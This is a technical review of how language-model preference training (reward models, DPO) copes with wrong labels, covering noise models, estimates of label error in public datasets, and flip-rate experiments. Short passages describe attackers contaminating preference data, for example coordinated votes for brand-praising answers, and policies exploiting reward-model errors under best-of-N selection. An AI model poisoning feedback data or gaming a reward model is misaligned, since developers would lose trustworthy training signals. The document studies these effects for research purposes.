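# Learning from unreliable preference labels: heavy-tailed noise, contamination and smoothing

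## How does a model learn from preference labels, and what can go wrong with a label?

Preference learning trains a machine-learning model on comparisons. A preference label records which of two outputs for the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models gather these labels because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea from early control problems to its fame with ChatGPT. Preference training is now one of several stages, along with imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks whose answers a program can check.

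Many preference labels are wrong, mostly for ordinary reasons. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) lists human error, ambiguity and faulty annotation pipelines, as well as deliberate manipulation, as causes of bad labels in machine learning generally. The harm from a wrong label depends on how the training procedure uses it.

### What a label records

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models, throughout. In one example from PRISM, the prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training data records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer,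 but not the annotator's reason or the strength of the preference.

Annotation forms often collect more than this. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers still reduced answers on the eight-point scale to a binary signal before training. Labels also come from chatbot users who see two answers side by side, and from other language models. According to Lambert, a strong model judges the answers in most of the popular datasets for direct preference training. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without using a judge.

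A preference label is correct if it marks the better of two outputs, even if both are false or otherwise bad. A "wrong label" is therefore always one that puts the two outputs in the wrong order.

### Two ways to train on labels

To get from choices to quality one needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every output y for a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward. An annotator who compares A with B picks A with probability

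P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, A wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, A wins 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

The Bradley-Terry model therefore already allows for labels that contradict the true ordering. When the gap between two outputs' scores is 1, about 27% of labels favour the worse output, and fitting the model to enough labels recovers the small gap from that frequency. Problems arise when labels contain errors that the formula doesn't account for.

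The older training route has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. For each label they compute the margin m, the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser, and they adjust the model to lower the logistic loss,

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

averaged over all labels. As Liu and colleagues point out, if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features.

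In the second stage reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the language model that produces the outputs, so that it earns a high score from the reward model. Left to itself this step goes wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what annotators have judged, and a policy that drifts far enough away will find outputs with high scores and little merit. So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the policy π for leaving it. The quantity to maximise is

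average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree. A larger β penalizes the policy more for moving away from π_ref.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution:

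π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible output, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone, with w for the labelled winner and l for the labelled loser:

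DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)) ).

This is again the logistic loss, with the expression inside σ as the margin. An output's score is now β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began.

DPO measures how much each output's log-probability has changed from the reference policy, and its margin depends only on the difference between the two changes. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −45, and training moves them to −55 and −50. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1. In DPO's terms, the policy now favours the winner with 73% probability, although it would still produce the loser about 150 times as often. Training can also lower the probability of both outputs, as long as the loser's falls by a larger factor,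 which Lambert counts among the method's known weaknesses.

### What one label does to the fit

Both routes lower the loss in small steps, and the size of the step that one pair contributes depends on the slope of the loss at its margin. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m). For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues write out the whole gradient for a pair:

−β · σ(−m) · (∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x)).

A training step raises the probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the labelled loser, with weight σ(−m). The weight is large when the current model ranks the loser above the winner.

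Suppose a model has already learned to tell good answers from bad ones and confidently scores the better answer in a pair 4 points above the other. If the label is correct, the margin is 4 and the weight is σ(−4) = 0.018, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If the winner and loser were swapped, the margin is −4 and the weight is σ(4) = 0.982. Other things being equal, this one bad label moves the model as much as about 55 good labels on equally clear pairs. With clean data, this weighting is useful because it focuses training on the pairs the model still gets wrong. But the weight depends only on the margin, so a mislabeled pair gets the same weight as a correctly labeled pair that the model misjudges by the same amount.

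The imbalance develops during training. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every label has a weight of one half. As the model learns the ordering that most labels support, the weights of correctly labelled pairs shrink and those of mislabelled pairs rise toward one. A model with enough capacity may eventually fit the mislabelled pairs too. Their weights then shrink, but only because the model has learned the mistakes and their margins have turned positive.

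In statistics, the influence of a data point is how far it can move the fitted model. Under squared error, the usual loss for fitting numbers, a point's pull on the model grows in proportion to its error, so a single extreme value can move the fit arbitrarily far. The logistic loss limits part of this influence, because σ(−m) never exceeds 1 however wrong the label is. In the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues describe, the pull of a pair is σ(−m) times the difference between the two outputs' features, so a bad label moves the model further when the two texts are very different than when they are nearly identical. The total shift also depends on how many other labels pull the opposite way.

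One can also soften the label itself. The loss so far treats each label as certain: the target probability that the winner is better is 1. A soft label replaces the 1 with some probability q between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, whereas with a soft label of q = 0.9 it is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where σ(m) is 0.9. The developer can set q for each pair from several people's votes, so that if seven in ten annotators choose A, the soft label is 0.7, or can use one value for the whole dataset. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes the second approach, weighting the two terms of the loss by 1 − ε and ε, where ε is the share of labels the developer believes are swapped.

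### Four kinds of error

"Noise" in this field covers at least four different things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The oldest idea attributes label noise to the annotator's perception. Each output has a true reward, and the annotator perceives that reward plus a random disturbance, then picks the output with the higher perceived score. An annotator who compares the same two nearly equal summaries twice may therefore pick a different one each time. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out this derivation. Gaussian disturbances give a slightly different curve, the probit model, which goes back to the 1920s. The size of the disturbance may also vary with the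 prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) works with such a model and notes that doubling both the rewards and the noise for a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Binary labels therefore cannot distinguish a strong preference under heavy noise from a weak preference under light noise.

Preference labels can also be affected by heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) lists among the established preference models. A Cauchy disturbance may be 2 on one occasion and 2,000 on the next. If annotators recorded their perceived scores, a single disturbance of 2,000 would dominate the average. But a binary label records only which perceived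 score was higher, so a disturbance of 2,000 can at most swap the winner and loser, as a disturbance of 2 can on a close pair. The term "heavy-tailed label noise" is therefore imprecise for binary labels. The heavy tail affects only how often labels are wrong on pairs that should be easy, so any harm must come from those errors.

Random flips are cruder. The annotator reaches a judgement, and then with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, the record comes out reversed. A tired worker presses the left key and means the right one. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is below one half, since at one half the labels would carry no information at all. The chance that the recorded label favours A is then

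(1 − ε) · σ(gap) + ε · σ(−gap),

where the gap is A's reward minus B's. With a flip rate of 10% this never rises above 90%, even if A is a correct answer and B is gibberish. Under Gumbel or Gaussian noise on the score, by contrast, errors all but vanish as the gap widens. Carelessness produces flips as well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models annotators who, through fatigue, misunderstanding or inattention, give an answer with no relation to their true preference. A blind choice between two outputs is right half the time, so a worker who skips the reading on one pair in five has a flip rate of 10%.

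In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, a fixed share of the data is bad. The bad data may be anything, and it need not be accidental. For example, a group of users might agree to vote, on a chatbot's feedback page, for every answer that praises a certain brand. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination for preference data in terms of an attacker who inspects the finished dataset and may then alter the outputs and labels of any pairs, up to the permitted share. This is harsher than Huber's own version, in which the bad points are drawn at random from some arbitrary distribution, without anyone seeing the good data first. Altering the outputs lets the attacker create pairs with very large feature differences, which are the second part of influence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning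 from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) leaves the outputs unchanged. It adds an arbitrary number to the reward gap inside σ, zero for most labels and possibly huge for a few, which covers both planted labels and accidental errors.

Noise can also be instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of error varies with the prompt, the outputs or the annotator. For example, someone who knows no chemistry might compare two answers about a reaction and pick the longer one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that hard and ambiguous items get more wrong labels than easy ones. To account for differences between annotators, Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a reliability factor for each person, so that a careful reader's choices follow the rewards closely and a careless reader's are nearly random. They add that a single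 factor per person is limited, because the same person can be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others.

Strictly speaking, noise on the hidden score is also instance-dependent, because it swaps close pairs more often than clear ones. The chemistry example differs because its errors consistently favour the longer answer. When noise favours neither output, the better one still comes out ahead on average, so more labels on the same pair will show which is better. But if most annotators habitually choose the longer answer, more labels only make the wrong ordering look more certain when the longer answer is worse.

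It is also impossible to tell from a single label what kind of error caused it. An accidental click, a deliberately false label and an honest misjudgement are all recorded the same way, with the wrong output marked as the winner. To tell them apart, a developer needs more information, such as several people's labels on the same pair or a record of who gave each label.

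## How many preference labels are wrong?

Preference labels have no known correct answers to check against, so researchers can't count the wrong ones directly. Instead, they have a second person judge the same pair, ask the same person again, or look for labels that a trained model contradicts. On one widely used dataset, these methods give figures from about 20% to 40%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

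### Agreement between people

The most quoted figures come from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the labels that Anthropic collected, now called HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. On about 320 of these pairs, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on it. The researchers had picked workers mainly for how well they wrote to the model, without checking their labels. They did not expect the workers to verify facts, and the workers often preferred replies with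 dead links.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Expertise doesn't seem to raise agreement much, since researchers who judged summaries in an earlier project agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

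Newer datasets do somewhat better. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged outputs against written criteria, and the developers still dropped 15% of the samples because the students could not agree on a winner.

How much error does a given agreement rate imply? Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators each get it wrong with probability e, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

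agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 73% then means that each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time, and 63% means about 25%. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, though, 63% agreement would mean that 37% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. If the two annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the formula underestimates the error rate.

Careful annotators can also disagree often. Two annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly will make the same choice only 61% of the time on a pair with a reward gap of 1. HH-RLHF contains many close pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured how similar the two replies in each pair were and found far more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset of model outputs that GPT-4 scored.

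### Labels that a model contradicts

Most public datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers can't measure agreement between annotators. They can instead use a model's predictions in place of a second annotator's labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. The paper uses the share of flagged samples as its estimate of the noise ratio, and also to decide how much data its own training method should ignore. The estimates are 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, a collection of Reddit replies, but only 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

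A flag means that the classifier could not reproduce the label from the text, not that the label is wrong. The difference matters especially for HH-RLHF, because Pan and colleagues use single replies, each with its own label, whereas the crowdworkers compared two. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, about twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe, so they probably split each pair and labelled the preferred reply good and the other bad. If both replies are good, one is still labelled "bad", and a classifier that sees it alone will flag it even though the annotator ranked the pair correctly.

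A classifier that learned nothing from single replies would contradict about half the labels, which is close to the SHP figure. In the three datasets with low ratios, annotators had scored each reply separately, so the classifier's task was easier. That alone could explain much of the gap between 1% and 39%. If most annotators favour long replies, the classifier learns to do the same. It can then miss labels that wrongly favour a long reply, and it will flag the few that correctly favour a short one.

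In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF labels, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they averaged the margin across the ten models, where the margin is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher even though all ten had trained on the opposite label. The average was −5.86 for a pair about how to study for a test, 0.0027 for a pair in which both replies answered a request for a running routine with a question, and 9.16 for a pair in which one reply refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied one.

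Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by average margin, split them into ten equal slices and trained a fresh reward model on each slice. Models trained only on the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than guessing on a validation set, and models trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. Models trained on the other slices did better than guessing. Wang and colleagues called these three rough groups incorrect, ambiguous and normal. They also had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. Reversing the incorrect group's labels before training also helped.

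If GPT-4's judgments are reliable, most of the lowest-ranked labels are wrong. But the two checks overlap, because GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set's labels. The ten models are not independent either, since they were trained on the same data and reproduce whatever tendencies most of the annotators share. Their vote identifies labels that go against the dataset's prevailing pattern, and a careful annotator with unusual taste will also produce such labels.

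Using a reward model from outside the dataset avoids part of this problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one to score several public DPO datasets and still found a "non-negligible" number of pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher. Labels and scores matched better on programming tasks, where syntax errors are easy to see.

### The same person, asked twice

When one person judges the same pair twice, differences in taste between people can't explain a mismatch. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They repeated their choice on 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called a reply "much better", and on 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same", so some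 of the mismatches may be changes to a tie. Even so, if people repeat only two thirds of their own choices, two different people will rarely agree much more often.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw a stronger conclusion from this kind of instability. They argue that many annotations record no preference at all, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They used two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in the second of which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. Both datasets contain scores on a 100-point scale, so the results concern ratings and only indirectly the choice between two outputs.

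Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often one rater scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, this happened in 36% of comparisons between similar items. For PRISM, they report 20% in the main results and about 55% in an appendix, which applies the same similarity threshold to a far larger pool of comparisons. The higher figure fits better with their finding that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent 56% of the time.

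They then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave clearly different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They read each case and attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. They selected only cases with conflicting scores, so these proportions do not measure how common missing opinions are in PRISM as a whole.

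In the filtering experiment, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts in PluriHarms by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance of that person's ratings on random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as across random prompts. The researchers treated a high ratio as a sign of weak or absent preferences and split the raters at the median ratio. For every prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the cutoff.

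Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Seventeen of 150 is 11%, and only adding the other 11 prompts brings the share close to 18.6%. The abstract also says that filtering shifts the mean rating by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves moves the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

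Even the smaller effects matter, because the consistent raters judged prompts more harmful, so removing the others makes the labels stricter. But the ratio is a doubtful measure of reliability. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the severity of their prompts, so prompts within one theme are not equivalent. A rater who gives a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 95 will have a higher variance within the theme, and so look less reliable, than a rater who gives both 90. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove some of the most discerning raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

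### Error, honest disagreement and near ties

When two labels conflict, one may be a mistake that the labeler would correct on a second look. A developer can pay for that second look, or give less weight to labels that seem suspect.

Two people may also hold stable and opposite views. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or about 7% when combinations of traits were included. Collecting more labels from the same population will measure a split like this more precisely but won't remove it, and changing the minority's labels to match the majority's would destroy accurate information. The developer can instead model groups of raters separately or use the vote share as a soft label. Ignoring the split can make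 the reward model worse. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

Near ties probably explain much of the rest. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a draw. Two human judges gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other in 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other did not. A form with no tie option would have forced those judges to pick a side, and many of their picks would have looked like errors. Relabelling such pairs wastes money because neither order is wrong. Leaving them out or giving them a soft label near 0.5 makes more sense. Bai and colleagues (2022), for example, discarded every comparison for which the worker had chosen the weakest level of preference.

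### Is real annotator error heavy-tailed?

With binary labels, heavy-tailed noise would show up as errors that persist on easy pairs. Direct evidence on this is thin.

A careless minority of raters could produce such errors. Early in Anthropic's data collection, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so one bad worker could have spoiled around 4% of it. Bai and colleagues banned a few people for very poor work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. But Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate cluster of bad raters in PluriHarms. Inconsistency varied smoothly across raters, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted it. This is evidence against a distinct careless group, as far as their ratio can be trusted.

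Otherwise reliable people might also make occasional gross errors. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested for this by mixing pairs of identical replies into a task where people rated similarity from 1 to 5. The raters gave identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 cases and never went below 4. Finding no gross errors in 48 cases is still compatible with a true rate as high as 6%, and rating similarity is easier than judging quality.

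The PluriHarms ratings look worse. On four pairs of prompts where Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other, 31 of 392 judgements, or 7.9%, put the pair in the wrong order by more than 15 points. But on three of the four pairs, the average ratings differed by only about 6 points, so those pairs may not have been easy to order.

The retest figures suggest heavy-tailed noise, but 46 pairs from ten people are too few to confirm it. People failed to repeat 26% of their "much better" choices. Heavy-tailed noise would produce this result, because a huge disturbance can make a pair look lopsided on one day and be gone three days later. However, ordinary Bradley-Terry noise with a reward gap of about 1.7 predicts the same repeat rate.

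Reward models give only indirect evidence of how many labels are wrong. Bai and colleagues found that their model's accuracy on helpfulness labels rose with the score gap almost exactly as the logistic curve predicts. This close match doesn't show that errors on easy pairs are rare, because a flexible model fits its scores to the labels, including the wrong ones. If 5% of the labels on easy pairs were wrong, the model could learn smaller gaps for those pairs and still match the curve. The "long-tailed" distribution that Wang and colleagues report describes how much their ten reward models disagreed with one another, not how many labels were wrong.

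None of these studies ran a proper test, which would measure how fast errors fall as pairs get easier. Such a test would have many people label pairs whose difficulty is known independently, such as correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problem.

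## How much damage do randomly flipped labels do?

Researchers measure the damage by swapping winner and loser in a random share of a dataset's pairs, training on the result and comparing it with training on the original labels. Accuracy usually falls slowly up to a flip rate of about 30%. Policies tend to degrade more, and they get worse very quickly beyond 40%.

### What flips do to the margins

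Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability p, and the flip rate is ε. The earlier formula for the chance that a recorded label favours A then simplifies to

observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flips therefore scale every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor. This factor is positive while ε is below one half, so the output that is truly preferred more often also wins more often in the data. A flexible model with enough labels still learns the right order, but with smaller margins.

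If p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability q corresponds to a margin of log(q / (1 − q)), so the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a margin close to zero keeps 60% of its size, but no margin can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. This uneven shrinkage also makes the labels slightly inconsistent with any set of scores. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, then A should beat C by about 4.39. After the flips the three margins are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two no longer add up to the third, so the model can fit all three only approximately.

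Smaller rewards keep the policy closer to the reference policy, because the best policy under the KL penalty depends on the rewards only through r/β. Halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling β. With unlimited labels, random flips mainly make training change the policy less, and a developer could largely compensate by choosing a smaller β.

### What changes with limited labels

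When there are few labels, random flips make it harder to tell which output is better. For a close pair, flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the better output's lead over a 50% win rate by 1 − 2ε, but barely changes the random error in the observed win rate. That error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same certainty takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

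| Flip rate | Observed probability when p = 0.9 | Margin | Labels needed for a close pair, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed, but raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples that number. With a large dataset, training can show no visible harm after the first increase and still fail after the second.

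Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a related result for DPO and two similar methods when training stops after a limited number of steps. If the model's internal representations already separate the two kinds of example well, the error stays near zero until the flip rate ε is close to one half. If the representations overlap, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found a similar tolerance for noise using 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The predicted scaling trend still held at each model size, but the fit was a little looser, and the paper suggests this is because noise needs more comparisons to average out. Bradley-Terry noise falls mostly on close pairs, so this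 is a milder test than flipping a third of the labels at random.

The derivation also assumes that the model learns the average label for each kind of pair. But with only one label per pair, a large enough model can memorise each label instead. Pan and colleagues argue that ordinary training forces a reward model to do this, because it minimises both the part of the expected loss measured against true labels and the part measured against wrong ones. But minimising both parts doesn't by itself imply memorisation. A model that gives one prediction for each kind of pair minimises the total loss by predicting the observed probability, 0.74 in the example. To memorise labels, the model must treat a flipped pair differently from similar pairs with correct labels, usually after seeing it several times.

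Shared parameters limit the damage from randomly flipped labels. The model uses the same parameters to score every pair, so a flipped label on one cooking question competes with correct labels on many others, and random flips have no common pattern for the model to learn. But on a rare topic with only a handful of labels, two or three flips can determine what the model learns.

### Two studies from 2024

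The two main early experiments seemed to disagree. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a collection of votes by chatbot users. They started from language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept most of their best accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
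|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |

Scores on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, were also fairly stable until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets were "extremely noise invariant".

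The percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model is 70% accurate without flips and keeps 95% of that accuracy, it falls to 66.5% and loses more than a sixth of its lead over chance. If it keeps 78.9%, it falls to about 55%.

As more labels were flipped, the predicted probability that the labelled winner was better moved towards 0.5, as expected from the derivation. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. This suggests that the original model was overconfident. It doesn't mean that the noisier model was better at predicting preferences, because a model that always predicted 50% would have no gap.

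Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested policies instead. They used DPO to train T5-Large (770 million parameters) on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, treated as the gold standard, labelled pairs of the policy's own outputs, and the researchers then added between 5% and 50% noise. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the same reward model scored the trained policy's answer above an answer from the policy before DPO.

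Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with win rates above 50%, but at 50% noise the policy was worse than before training. Gao and colleagues also tried Bradley-Terry noise and Gaussian noise on the rewards. At equal error rates, neither differed significantly from random flips.

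The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The "30 pp drop" that Gao and colleagues report in their abstract occurs only at noise rates above 40%, and Shen and colleagues saw performance deteriorate once 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. The remaining question is why a policy can lose a good deal of quality while accuracy hardly changes.

### Why policy quality can fall further than accuracy

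Accuracy counts only whether the better output gets the higher score, so a pair still counts as correct if its margin shrinks from 2.20 to 0.32. DPO itself shows the same pattern in accuracy. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), Pythia-2.8B trained with ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly with no added flips, 62.9% with 20% flipped and 57.0% with 40% flipped. So the apparent robustness in 2024 came at least partly from the choice of measure. The robustness also depends on the errors being random. When flips depended on length, a flip rate of only 10% cut accuracy to 51.7%.

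*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured margins and accuracy on the same reward models. It trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. Compared with training on the original labels, flipping 10% of them lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points but changed the order of the two replies on about 11% of test pairs. Some of these changes corrected mistakes and others introduced new ones, so they mostly cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

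Wu estimates that the average margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. It should halve at about 25% according to the derivation, or at a lower rate if the margins are large. Only DeBERTa's estimate fits this. But Wu trained no models at flip rates between 30% and 50%, so the estimate for Gemma depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

DPO turns small margins into small changes in the policy, and a policy that has barely changed will not often beat its starting point. This explains much of what Gao and colleagues saw. It also explains why their attempt to limit the damage with a larger β failed and sometimes made the results worse, because flips already have the effect of a larger β. However, shrinkage can't explain all of the damage. With half the labels flipped, the ideal DPO policy would stay where it started and win 50% of comparisons. The actual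 policy did worse, so it must have learned something harmful from labels that contained no information.

Another explanation is that policy training exploits small errors in the reward. Wu tested a simple version of this with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not change which reply wins, because the replies stay in the same order. But an error that gives one reply too high a score matters more as N grows, since that reply is then likely to win. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies, used the noisy reward models to choose among them, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels.

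The gain from selection shrank as more labels were flipped, and it disappeared at 50%. Yet every noisy reward model gave its own choices higher scores as N increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. This is good evidence that noisy reward models can mislead a selection process, though the judge was itself trained on HH-RLHF and is not an independent standard of quality. The result is less relevant to the 2024 gap because Gao and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, which doesn't involve searching for outputs that a separate reward model overrates.

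If 25% of the labels in a dataset are already wrong and a researcher flips a random 30%, some flips correct old errors, and the total error rate comes to 0.25 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 40%. That is in the range where damage grows fast, which may help explain why Llama 2 lost so much accuracy on HH-RLHF. But it can't explain why the policies looked more fragile than the reward models, because existing errors should have hurt the reward models more. Shen and colleagues, who tested reward models, added flips to public labels that already contained errors, while Gao and colleagues, who tested policies, started from labels that agreed perfectly with their gold model.

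The difference in measures is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, but the matter is not settled. No experiment has trained reward models and policies on the same flipped labels and compared margins, accuracy and independently judged answers at every flip rate.

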